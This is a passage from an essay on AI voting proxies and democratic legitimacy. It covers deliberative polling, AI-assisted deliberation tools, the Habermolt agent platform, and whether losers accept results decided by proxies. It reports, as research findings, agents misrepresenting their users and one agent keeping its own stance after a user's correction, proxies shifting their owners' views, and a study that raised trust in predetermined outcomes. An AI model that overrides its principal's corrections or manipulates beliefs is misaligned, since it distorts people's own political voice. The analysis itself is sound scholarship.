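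Such voters would lose little if a proxy copied the party line. But politicians choose that line knowing they will have to defend it to people who might stop supporting them. Parties still have reason to persuade people if the proxy keeps up with current opinion, but almost none if it relies on last year's opinions.

Przeworski, who values elections for keeping the peace, doubts that discussion always helps. Two sides who talk honestly may only learn how deeply they disagree, and may end up more willing to fight.

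### Whether taking part changes people

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider a question. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, have them talk in small moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

America in One Room did this in September 2019 with about 500 American voters, who spent a long weekend in a Texas hotel discussing subjects such as immigration and health care. Compared with similar people who stayed at home, the participants moved closer together on many of the proposals that most divided the parties, and they came to dislike the other side less. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI to support discussion, describes the drop in hostility as persistent and cites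 gains in factual knowledge from other deliberative polls.

A proxy trained on the participants' views before that weekend would have misrepresented many of them after it. But even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people, and everyone else gets campaign leaflets and online arguments. Ordinary elections do not provide discussion of that quality, so proxies cannot take it away.

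It is also unclear how much of the change comes from talking. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) found that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while taking in information and reflecting on it than during the formal discussions. If private thought causes much of the change, a voter can form a view without going to a meeting, but she still needs some reason to start thinking.

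Having to vote might be that reason. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks tested the idea during the 2007 Quebec election, in an experiment published in 2008. They paid students to complete surveys, but half would get the money only if they also voted. The students who had to vote to be paid showed little or no gain in political knowledge or engagement over the others.

This is good evidence against the fear that citizens who stop casting ballots will stop thinking about politics, because it suggests that casting ballots was not what made them think. The experiment was small, though, and people paid to vote can do so without learning anything. It also gave people an extra reason to vote in one election, whereas proxies would remove the need to vote for years. People who had never expected to decide anything might not read the news or know whom to ask.

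Elster gives a reason to expect such a slow effect. He argues that taking part in politics educates people only as a by-product of deciding something that matters. Jurors learn to weigh evidence because a defendant's freedom depends on them, and they would learn less from a mock trial. By the same reasoning, if a town left its votes to proxies and held debates to keep its citizens in practice, few people might come.

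### AI that helps people discuss

The best-known system for helping a group find common ground is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in October 2024. Revel and Pénigaud describe how it works. Each member first writes an opinion privately. A language model then drafts several statements that the group might accept. Another model, which has learned from each member's rankings on other questions, predicts how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, and shows the members the four leading drafts. They rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement. Anthis and colleagues note that participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

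Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to one another, however. Revel and Pénigaud expect its name to cause controversy, because Habermas was interested in what happens when people try to justify themselves to each other, and adding up written statements does not replace that. They still rate the machine above tools that only infer what people want, because it lets people reconsider what they wrote.

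Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI only to prepare people for discussions with each other. They put 1,173 Americans in groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies, such as a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. Others answered the same kinds of question alone, in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

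A language model then scored each discussion for qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussions, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme. The chatbot helped only in groups whose members disagreed to begin with.

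It also changed when people reconsidered. After seven minutes with the chatbot, 14% of participants had moved between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral, compared with 6% after the video. The 6% roughly indicates how many people change their answer for no particular reason. The groups that had watched the video caught up during the discussion, and by the end people in all three conditions had moved by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Since the chatbot changed neither the total movement nor its direction, Li and colleagues think it is unlikely to have steered anyone. All this took about half an hour, which suggests that a proxy's information can go out of date quickly when people discuss a question.

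Enríquez and colleagues collect other examples. One system suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics, which improved their conversations without changing their views on policy. In another experiment, people who saw accurate charts of what others believed found more agreement across party lines. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support every stage of a discussion but never draw the conclusions, and they want it kept at a distance from formal decisions.

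### Habermolt, where agents do the discussing

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents hold discussions without their users having to take part (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). Each agent learns about its user by chatting with her and keeps notes on her values in a text file. At intervals she chooses, it goes through the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes a short opinion on her behalf, may propose a statement the whole group could support, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, and the winning statement stands as the group's consensus until the rankings change.

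Participants don't have to be present at the same time. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking, and those agents can move it up or down later. A user can also send her agent to a particular discussion, and the agent first interviews her on the topic. When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, the site had hosted 140 discussions, in which 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions.

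Low and colleagues checked whether the opinions varied as much as the users might. They measured the similarity of each pair of opinions within a discussion, on a scale where 1 means the software treats two texts as having the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the user began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

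Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity between agents' opinions probably does not come from one company's model. Agents with more notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. The comparison with interviews is less certain because it rests on 33 opinions from users keen enough to be interviewed, who may hold more distinctive views. But Fell's agents on household energy were also too similar to one another.

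Sameness among agents matters because a discussion needs some disagreement. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents drafted rules for swarms of AI systems, and every one ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget instead. Simulated people may also be harder to persuade than real ones. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they changed their attitudes less than real people did when asked to consider the other side of a question, although the wording of the request differed slightly between the two groups.

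Habermolt's users could edit anything their agents had written. A weekly email showed each user the recent action by their agent that a language model judged most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, may not have cared about non-binding discussions, or may never have checked what their agents wrote.

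Low and colleagues could closely examine corrections from only 12 exchanges between users and agents, about half of them prompted by a special email. Users most often softened claims that were too strong, for instance by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, or added a consideration that the agent had left out. The site's instructions probably caused some of this, because they required agents to state a clear position in the first sentence, never present both sides, and avoid words like "however". An agent following these instructions would leave out its user's reservations.

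Correcting an agent could also be frustrating. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, arguing that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent rewrote the opinion to accept the point about the Soviet Union but still supported world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction affected only what the agent wrote afterwards, so similar opinions in older discussions stayed the same.

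The site also could not distinguish a user who was correcting her agent's mistake from one who had changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. The answers would help show whether people keep forming views while their agents talk for them, which the trial leaves open. A user might change her mind after reading the winning statement, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

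Anthis and colleagues measured changes of mind in an experiment with 746 Americans. Each participant helped divide an AI safety budget through three processes, with a different topic each time. In one, she discussed the budget directly with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed her and then discussed the budget on her behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget alone. She gave her own preferred division before and after each process. Direct discussion changed it by 15.4 percentage points on average, and being represented by an agent changed it by 13.9.

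People who sat out the discussion therefore changed their answers about nine-tenths as much as people who took part. This is encouraging for proxies and fits the finding that much of the change in citizens' juries happens outside the formal discussion. But some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question twice, since the experiment had no group that did nothing in between. Participants in the "direct" discussions also talked only with machines, so none had to explain a choice to a neighbour who would lose money by it. One person represented by an agent complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

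### When owners adopt their proxy's views

A proxy that tells its owner what she supposedly thinks could change her views. In the model by Chen and colleagues, one voter's support for public transport is 80, but her proxy expresses 62. Suppose she reads its report every week and moves a tenth of the way towards it. Her support falls to 78.2 after one week, about 66 after ten weeks and about 51 after a year. Each week, her distance from the language model's default of 50 shrinks by a factor of 1 − a(1 − λ), where a is the share of the gap she closes and λ is again the weight on her real view.

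A neighbour who started at 20 would reach about 49 in the same year, and the two would seem to have found common ground without ever speaking. The proxy would also appear to become more accurate, misstating her view by 18 points at first and by fewer than 10 after ten weeks, because her view has moved towards the proxy's. Real people hear other views and would not drift so steadily, so the danger depends on how large a is in practice.

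The most direct evidence that people can mistake somebody else's answers for their own comes from Swedish experiments that did not involve AI. During the 2010 election campaign, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people about issues that divided the left and the right, secretly altered some of their answers, and asked them to explain the altered answers. People noticed few of the changes, and many gave reasons for positions they had not taken. In later experiments by the same group, some of the resulting changes in attitude lasted a week.

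AI versions of oneself can be persuasive as well. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people facing a major life decision met an avatar of their future self. When the avatar presented only one option, about twice as many people moved towards that option as in a control group. When the system suggested an option they had not been considering, 20% chose it, compared with 2.7% of the control group. These were personal decisions, and people may be harder to persuade about politics, or easier if they have no settled view.

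Other findings suggest that people keep some distance from what an AI writes. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants read more hopeful versions of their own thoughts, which an AI had written in the first person. Many treated the text as a stranger's advice, and one found it harder to accept because it was in the first person. A proxy that wrote "I believe" might make its owner wary in the same way. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an AI's answer strengthened people's beliefs about factual claims more than their opinions, and in 22% of cases it changed nothing.

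The owner of an accurate proxy faces a different risk. A proxy that mirrors her opinions may leave her more certain of them. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme, while the users considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports a similar gap between impression and effect. People rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. (People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of this.)

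Researchers could measure the feedback in a trial of proxies by hiding the reports from a randomly chosen half of the owners for a year. If the views of owners who saw the reports moved closer to the model's default than those of owners who didn't, the reports would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to interview both groups about their views without involving the proxy.

### Helping people discuss or speaking for them

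An AI that helps people discuss a question still needs their time. Low and colleagues point out that participants in the Habermas Machine have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how many questions it can cover. An agent on Habermolt, however, can join every discussion on the site. When nobody would otherwise discuss a question, as with most of the proposals in Madrid's budget, an agent's second-hand opinion may be better than nothing, and it doesn't replace any real debate.

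But on questions that people would otherwise argue about, a proxy with standing authority takes away a reason to argue, while a good adviser can give its user more material for the argument. Both the Habermolt results and the experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggest that being interviewed about a topic helps people form a view, and Li and colleagues show that the right questions can prepare people for a discussion with others. A proxy could also act as an adviser by interviewing its owner on each bill, putting the best opposing argument to her, and voting only afterwards.

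That would take time too. At ten minutes a bill, the 9,000 or so bills that Hidalgo counts in one Congress would take 1,500 hours, but the 300 that became law would take 50, or about half an hour a week for two years. Many people might manage some of that if they could choose the subjects, but they would still form their views in private. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, fears that personalised political messages will replace a common debate with millions of separate conversations, in which a pensioner and a young environmentalist hear different arguments for the same measure and never have to answer each other's. Proxy owners could end up in much the same position, even if each had been interviewed well.

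Altman also worries about speed. In 2024, Qatar held a referendum on ending elections to its legislature only a few weeks after announcing it, and almost 91% approved. Altman proposes a compulsory pause between a citizens' initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, with time set aside for moderated public debate. Proxies could decide on a hospital merger the day the board announced it, so a town that used them would need such a pause even more than one that votes on paper.

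## Check that losers have reason to accept the result

Some residents will lose a vote on a hospital merger however long the town discusses it. Suppose the merger passes by 520 votes to 480, and one of the 480 is a nurse whose ward will close. Whether she has a duty to accept the result depends on the decision's normative legitimacy, and whether she believes she has one is a matter of its perceived legitimacy. She might also comply only because resisting would be too burdensome, which involves neither kind of legitimacy. We therefore can't use a survey to establish whether people have a duty to accept a result decided by AI proxies, or a philosophical argument to predict whether the nurse will pay the new hospital levy.

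### Who has agreed to what

One old view is that a government may rule people who have agreed to it. Actual consent is agreement that someone really gives, such as a new citizen's oath, but few people born in a country ever take such an oath. In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke relied on tacit consent, which people give through their conduct. He thought that anyone who owned land in a country, or just travelled on its roads, had agreed to obey its laws while doing so. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

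Voting looks like better evidence of consent than using a road. In the 1960s, the Oxford political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the winner's authority, even if they opposed the winner. Herbert Spencer had mocked this kind of argument in 1851. He objected that if people consent by voting for the winner, by voting against him (because they took part) and by staying at home (because they did not protest), nobody can refuse.

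A citizen who gives an AI proxy standing authority has at least agreed to let it vote for her. In ordinary law, an agent's acts count as those of the person he represents if they fall within the authority that person gave him, so the proxy's vote on a bill she never saw could still be her vote. But the authority covers only what she understood when she gave it. If the company later replaces the model, or switches it from voting as she would to voting for her long-term good, her authority no longer covers its votes.

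Some proxies would treat silence as approval. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) when silence can count as consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that he wants to move the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, they have agreed, because they all know that he has asked, how long they have and how to object, and because objecting is easy and would do them little harm. A proxy that messages its owner on Monday, offering to vote for the merger on Friday unless she stops it, could meet these conditions. It would not meet them if it sent forty messages a week and she had stopped opening them, yet the company's records would look the same. It is similarly unclear whether the Habermolt users who never corrected their agents had consented.

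Even when an owner fully understands what she is signing, her signature settles only the relationship between her and her own proxy. Suppose the nurse refused a proxy and voted by hand, and her side lost to 520 votes, 300 of them cast by software. Her neighbours agreed to let software vote for them, but they could not consent to the result on her behalf. If the result binds her, it must be for some reason other than her consent. The same is true of paper elections, which is why many philosophers now base the authority of democratic decisions on something other than consent.

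### What a correct prediction is worth

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. It is the natural justification for replacing ballots with predictions, because the state could claim to be doing only what citizens would have chosen. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the best-known use of the idea, asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not.

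The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. On Wednesday, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on the ground that he would have accepted the offer two days earlier. Likewise, if the nurse opposes the merger in June, the town can't bind her to it on the ground that she would have backed it in March, even if it has correctly calculated that she would have.

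A defender of proxies could reply that good software would predict the nurse's June opinion. We do sometimes act on predictions of what people want now. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient because she would almost certainly want them to and they cannot ask her in time. But officials can ask the nurse. They would have to justify relying on a prediction by arguing that asking her about everything would take too much of her time, which is persuasive for a parking rule but much less so for closing her ward.

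Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements could still draw attention to a separate argument that an arrangement is fair. For example, if people who did not know whether they would fall ill would choose a particular health system, that system probably does not favour the healthy. Proxies' predictions don't support this kind of argument, because they predict how people would vote with their actual interests and prejudices. If proxies correctly predict that 52% of a town would vote to keep out a minority, we learn something about those voters, but we get no reason to think the policy is fair.

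The accuracy tests also measure only whether software can predict how the nurse would vote. To claim that she would have consented to the outcome, the town would have to predict whether she would accept losing, and a voter's opinion of a merger may reveal little about that.

In a 2017 article on the value of autonomy, David Enoch makes the best case for giving hypothetical consent some weight. He distinguishes having the final say over one's life from living by one's deepest commitments, and argues that hypothetical consent can matter for the second. An accurate proxy could help produce laws that fit a citizen's commitments without giving her the final say. People who lack the time to vote on most bills might settle for that benefit. But it helps the nurse only if she is also committed to the way the town made the decision. If she thinks counting predictions is an insult, a correct prediction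 of her opinion will not make her accept defeat.

### Equality and self-rule

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the duty to accept defeat on equality. People disagree about justice, and everyone makes mistakes and tends to favour their own interests, so no one can expect others to defer to their judgement. A just society must treat its members as equals in ways they can see for themselves, and giving each an equal say does that. If the nurse tried to block the merger after losing the vote, she would be putting her judgement above her neighbours' and treating them as inferiors.

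This argument works well if her neighbours voted themselves or approved what their proxies did. If software cast 300 of the votes for people who had never heard of the merger, it is less clear whose judgement she would be slighting. Her neighbours could answer that they had judged their proxies trustworthy, much as many voters trust a party without reading its programme. That seems a fair reply, but Christiano's requirement that people can see that they count equally is harder to satisfy. Qi and colleagues' model understated Democratic support among less educated voters, who could not have discovered the error from the count.

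Christiano also thinks that a democratic decision has no authority when it denies some people equal standing, for example by taking away their votes. A proxy system that kept misreading one group after its operators knew about the problem would come close to denying that group equal standing. Losers from that group would have a good reason to reject the result, whether or not they knew it.

Niko Kolodny, who also defends democracy as a form of equality, makes a distinction that applies closely to proxies. In *Rule Over None*, a pair of articles from 2014, he separates correspondence, where decisions match what a person wants, from influence, where her choices affect those decisions. A dictator who follows opinion polls gives his subjects correspondence without influence. Kolodny argues that the complaint against the dictator is that he stands above everyone else, so matching their wishes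 more closely does not answer it. He thinks each citizen should have an equal opportunity to influence the decision.

An accuracy score measures correspondence. A proxy also gives its owner influence if she can instruct and overrule it and her instructions change how it votes. Even perfect predictions give her no influence if they replace her ballot.

Lechterman imagines a machine that governs better than people can. This is a harder case because the machine is not a fellow citizen, so the equality defence may fail against it. People who value democracy for its results could object that today's AI is biased and easy to hack. Lechterman replies that once engineers have solved those problems, such people would be morally obliged to hand over power. He concludes that either democracy may become obsolete or its supporters need better arguments.

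Companies would build and update real proxies, and governments would license them, whereas the argument against the equality defence assumes that nobody controls the machine. Anyone who could change how much weight a million trustee proxies give to the future would have far more influence than other citizens, which is the inequality that Kolodny objects to. The equality defence therefore applies to any proxy system that people run. It would fail only if the machine were beyond everyone's control, and people who care about results should worry about a ruler that nobody could correct.

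Losers pose a problem for the defence of democracy as self-rule, because the merger did not come from the nurse's will either. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in 1762 that a citizen who loses a vote discovers that she was mistaken about the general will, but few losers would accept this. A more modest answer is that the loser helped make the decision by arguing and voting, even though she did not get what she wanted. If a proxy argued and voted for her without her attention, she learns about her defeat much as she would learn about a stranger's.

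### Whether voting makes people comply

Experiments can test whether losers actually accept results. Przeworski doubted in 1999 that taking part gives people a duty to respect the result, partly because he agreed with the jurist Hans Kelsen that people being equally important does not prove that the majority should prevail. He also cited the lack of evidence that participation makes people comply.

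*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) provides some evidence from an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money for projects such as roads and wells. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose their proposals by direct vote. The other 32 used the programme's usual meetings, which an average of about 48 people attended, many of them officials. In the villages that voted, turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

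Each village chose a general project and a separate women's project. Voting did not change the type of general project that villages chose, but villagers liked the decisions much more. Across both projects, the share who thought the choice at least somewhat matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and more people called the choice fair. The share who said they would contribute labour to the project rose from 70% to 84%. Approval of the village head and the president did not change, so villagers were not just in a better mood about government. The improvement remained after Olken controlled for how well each project matched villagers' own preferences.

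He asked people what they would contribute but did not observe what they gave. The votes also affected where projects went, favouring smaller and more central hamlets. Most important for proxies, the alternative to voting was a small meeting that officials could dominate. Villagers may have valued voting itself, or they may have been glad to take the decision out of the officials' hands, which accurate proxies could also do. A future experiment could add villages where proxies vote and count the days of labour that people on the losing side actually contribute.

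A laboratory experiment comes closer to separating the effect of voting from the effect of the policy. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) put 276 Brown University students into groups of four to play a game in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 60, and the partner earned 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to adopt a fine that would cut the cheater's earnings from 60 to 48. A computer then chose at random whether to follow the vote. If it ignored the vote, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students were told whether their vote had been followed.

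The fine made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. If p is the chance that a partner cooperates, cooperating pays better only if 50p + 10(1 − p) is more than 48p + 40(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 94%. Students therefore had to be very confident that their partners would cooperate. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round after the vote.

| Student's own vote | Fine, chosen by the group | Fine, imposed by the computer | No fine, chosen by the group | No fine, imposed by the computer |
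|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

These students voted the same way and faced the same rules, so the difference between 82% and 58% must come from how the group got the fine. This is the kind of evidence Przeworski lacked, but it comes from the winners. Students who opposed the fine and got it through a vote cooperated no more than opponents on whom the computer imposed it. For students who wanted the fine and didn't get it, losing the vote rather than being overruled by the computer made no clear difference, since the gap between 15% and 4% could easily be chance. These losing groups were small, with 17 and 25 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

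Losers did change two rounds after the fine began. By then, opponents of a fine the group had chosen were cooperating about 31 points more than opponents of an imposed one, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. The difference faded in the last few rounds. Similarly, the nurse might pay her town's levy because everyone around her is paying it.

Suppose 1,000 households behave like these students, with 520 for a levy and 480 against. About 623 will pay if the households choose the levy by vote, compared with about 503 if an official imposes it. Almost all the extra payers supported the levy. If people treat a proxy's vote like the computer's decision, a town that watches only the losers could miss a loss of cooperation among the winners. Nobody knows whether people would treat a proxy's vote that way. A cheap way to find out would be to add a third condition to the experiment,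 in which software predicts each student's vote from the first ten rounds and the group follows the predicted majority.

Part of the effect would probably survive proxy voting. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* distinguishes three ways in which voting on a rule can change behaviour. Groups that choose a rule contain more people who like it, the result shows members what the others think, and the act of choosing may itself add a "democracy premium". Accurate proxies would still pass rules that people like, and their totals would still show members what others think if people trusted them. But proxies put the premium at risk, and Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 14 points of the 50-point rise in cooperation after the students chose a fine.

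### How it feels to lose

*Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and three other political scientists, is the main study of this subject in real elections. It uses surveys from many democracies to compare people who voted for winning and losing parties. Losers were generally less satisfied with how democracy worked and trusted government less. The gap depends partly on institutions, and earlier work by Anderson found that it was smaller where losing parties kept a share of power.

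If AI proxies voted on bills, a voter who now loses one election every four years would instead see a result for every law. If she were on the losing side of 45% of the roughly 300 laws that Congress passes in two years, her app would show about 135 defeats and 165 victories. Those frequent small victories might help her accept the system in a way that a single election cannot, unless the proxies exaggerate partisan divisions.

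Fair procedures may do less to make people accept decisions than reformers hope. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, Swedish political scientists, concluded from a series of experiments published in 2019 that whether people get the decision they want affects their acceptance far more than how officials make it. If they are right, replacing voters with proxies may reduce acceptance less than philosophers expect, and adding explanations may restore less of it.

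### Explaining defeat

Suyash Fulay, who led the simulation of delegate and trustee models, has tested whether AI can help people accept defeat. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans who do short online tasks for pay to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. The final screen always showed that the decision had gone against the participant.

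The experiment varied whether participants first gave a 45-minute voice interview to an AI about their lives and beliefs, and whether they saw a picture of the "crowd" before learning the result. This gave four groups of 42 to 48 people. The picture showed each earlier interviewee as a small figure, positioned by how strongly a language model predicted that the person would support the proposal. The predictions matched interviewees' own stated positions 82% of the time. Participants who saw the crowd opened the profiles of at least three people with different views and heard recordings of them describing their experiences.

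Seeing the crowd raised people's understanding of how the group had reached the decision by 0.77 standard deviations and their trust in the decision by 0.71. An increase of 0.71 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to above about three-quarters of it. Their stated willingness to go along with the decision rose by 0.34 and their feeling that their input mattered by 0.29, but the true size of both effects could be close to zero. Their support for the policies hardly changed. So people could understand and trust a decision more while still thinking it wrong, which is what losers' consent requires.

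These figures are for people the AI had not interviewed. Among those it had interviewed, the visualization raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people had invested more in the process and so reacted more strongly when it went against them. Proxy owners are likely to resemble them, because a good proxy needs a long interview. The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but feeling heard may also raise their expectations and make losing more disappointing.

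The result was also fake. Each participant saw profiles that the researchers had chosen so that average predicted support would match a predetermined outcome. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that supported it. This was a sensible way to study defeat, and the recordings were genuine. But it means the tool raised trust in decisions that no majority had made. One participant who doubted the percentages was reassured by hearing a recording of their own interview, although it was no evidence that the count was accurate. A government could do the same with a proxy system, and citizens would see its decisions as more legitimate even though they weren't.

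Experiments with crowd workers can show that a design changes how people feel about a simulated loss within an hour, but they cannot show much about national elections. Losing did not affect the workers' wages, no candidate told them that the result was fraudulent, and they did not have to live under the decision for four years. They had also agreed to share their voices, and people who would refuse to speak to an AI interviewer are probably the least likely to accept its count. The researchers measured what people said about complying but could not see whether they would comply. Everyone also cast a vote, so the experiment does not test whether losers would accept a result if proxies voted for them.

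Interviews with 22 participants give some idea of what losers want. Several asked who had voted which way, why the proposal had failed and whether they could vote again. One anonymous participant admitted trusting the process when a proposal passed and doubting it when one failed. Some compared the system unfavourably with town elections, where they can see public counts and know which officials are responsible. Participants were generally happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but did not want it to make the final decision.

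Andrew Sorota, who works on AI and democracy at the Office of Eric Schmidt, doubts that better explanations would be enough. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, he argues that people want others to recognise them as equals whose voices count, and that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He admits that representative democracy already gives most citizens little more than an occasional symbolic act of consent. He proposes that AI help citizens deliberate, and that citizens have clear ways to challenge and override its decisions.

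### What surveys show

Public opinion was already divided before most people had used a chatbot. The 2021 IE University survey found that a narrow majority of Europeans favoured replacing some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China but only 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the question was about replacing politicians rather than voters.

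People are usually more willing to accept AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, more people supported AI that helps members of parliament decide than AI or robots that replace them, and resistance to handing over decisions was especially strong in the UK. Women and older people were more sceptical. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found that support for AI in government offices also fell as its role moved from routine tasks to decisions that need judgement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which people consistently regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but viewed AI that supported human decision-makers more favourably.

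American surveys are harder to reconcile. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,000 adults surveyed in March were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterm elections. Such advice is the mildest use of a proxy that still involves the voter. Yet Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) found that 41% of 1,496 likely voters under 40 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an AI system control of most policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, sponsored the poll and presented the results as a warning.

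The difference in age between the two samples explains some of this, and a question about removing politicians invites people to vent their anger at them. People may also trust themselves more than they trust Congress. If so, replacing lawmakers would appeal to many people who would not let software choose for them, and support for AI in government would be a poor guide to support for proxies. None of these surveys covered whether people would accept losing to votes cast by their neighbours' proxies.

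There is reason to expect that losers in particular would distrust AI proxies. Pickering and colleagues found that people who trust the government are more willing to accept AI in parliament, and Anderson and his co-authors found that losers trust the government less. A government that introduced proxies soon after winning an election would therefore meet the most suspicion from the losing side, whose acceptance it would most need. Pickering and colleagues also cite a British experiment in which support for AI in public services rose with accuracy, openness and a way to appeal, and fell when private companies took part, as they would under most proposals for proxies.

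In Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, a press release about the parliamentary study, Pickering says that "democracy depends on consent". He means public acceptance, which a government can lose in a week without any change in its right to rule. It can also keep that acceptance for years while treating people unjustly. Sorota recalls that the Dutch government checked welfare benefits using automated systems with little human involvement, and that these systems contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. When the scandal became public, it helped bring down the government in 2021, so ministers were held responsible for what the software had done. If the software had also been casting the votes, the families would have had to rely on it to punish those ministers.

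## Check that voting stays equal, secret and open to inspection

A voter whose side loses a paper election can judge the result by more than an official's explanation. She voted when everyone else did, nobody saw how she marked her ballot, and she could have stayed to watch the count. Voters rarely think about these arrangements, but AI voting proxies would change all of them.

### When nearly everyone votes

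Emilee Chapman (2019) argues in *The Distinctive Value of Elections and the Case for Compulsory Voting* that elections matter because they are when a country tries to get everyone to take part. People also influence governments by petitioning, donating or standing for office, but no country expects all its citizens to do those things. India set up nearly a million polling places for its 2014 general election so that people in the remotest areas could vote. In a 2004 survey of 40 countries, more than half the respondents in 37 of them rated always voting in elections 6 or 7 out of 7 as a duty of good citizens. More than half rated keeping watch on the government that highly in only 22 countries.

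Chapman gives several reasons to value near-universal voting. It concentrates attention on politics, so someone with a new issue to raise has an audience. (American Google searches for "politics" peak in the October before a presidential election.) Poor or unorganised people can rely on others like them to vote, which makes their own votes more worthwhile. It reminds officials that they answer to every citizen, including the quiet ones. And when nearly everyone has voted, a defeated politician will struggle to claim that a silent majority agrees with him.

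She also draws on Dennis Thompson's book *Just Elections* (2002), which argues that both the state and its citizens express attitudes through elections. The state shows what it thinks of its citizens by asking all of them to vote. Citizens who go to the polls on the same day, visibly doing the same thing, "demonstrate their willingness to contribute on equal terms to the democratic process". Early and postal voting have already weakened this effect in many countries.

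Chapman uses the argument to defend compulsory voting, which often raises turnout by 15 percentage points or more. Proxies seem to offer the same benefit without fines. In Aarau's participatory budget, according to Pournaras, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted. If proxies had voted for everyone else, turnout would have been 100%, but software would have cast 88% of the ballots.

### Full turnout by proxy

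Proxies would meet some of Chapman's conditions very well, because poor voters could be certain that others like them would vote, and officials would face an electorate that included everyone. Australia has had compulsory federal voting since 1924, and Chapman cites evidence that it helped the Labor party and moved policy to the left. This is what one would expect if the extra voters were poorer and knew what they wanted. Accurate proxies for the same people might have had a similar effect.

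AI proxies would do much worse at drawing people into elections. Chapman considers a proposal by the philosopher Jason Brennan to let a random sample of citizens choose the government. If 20,000 people out of 200 million voted in each presidential election, someone who lived through 20 elections would have a 1 in 500 chance of ever taking part. Chapman replies that even if the sample represented the country perfectly, the election would seem to have little to do with her. An owner whose proxy has standing authority is in a similar position, since she doesn't have to do anything when an election is held.

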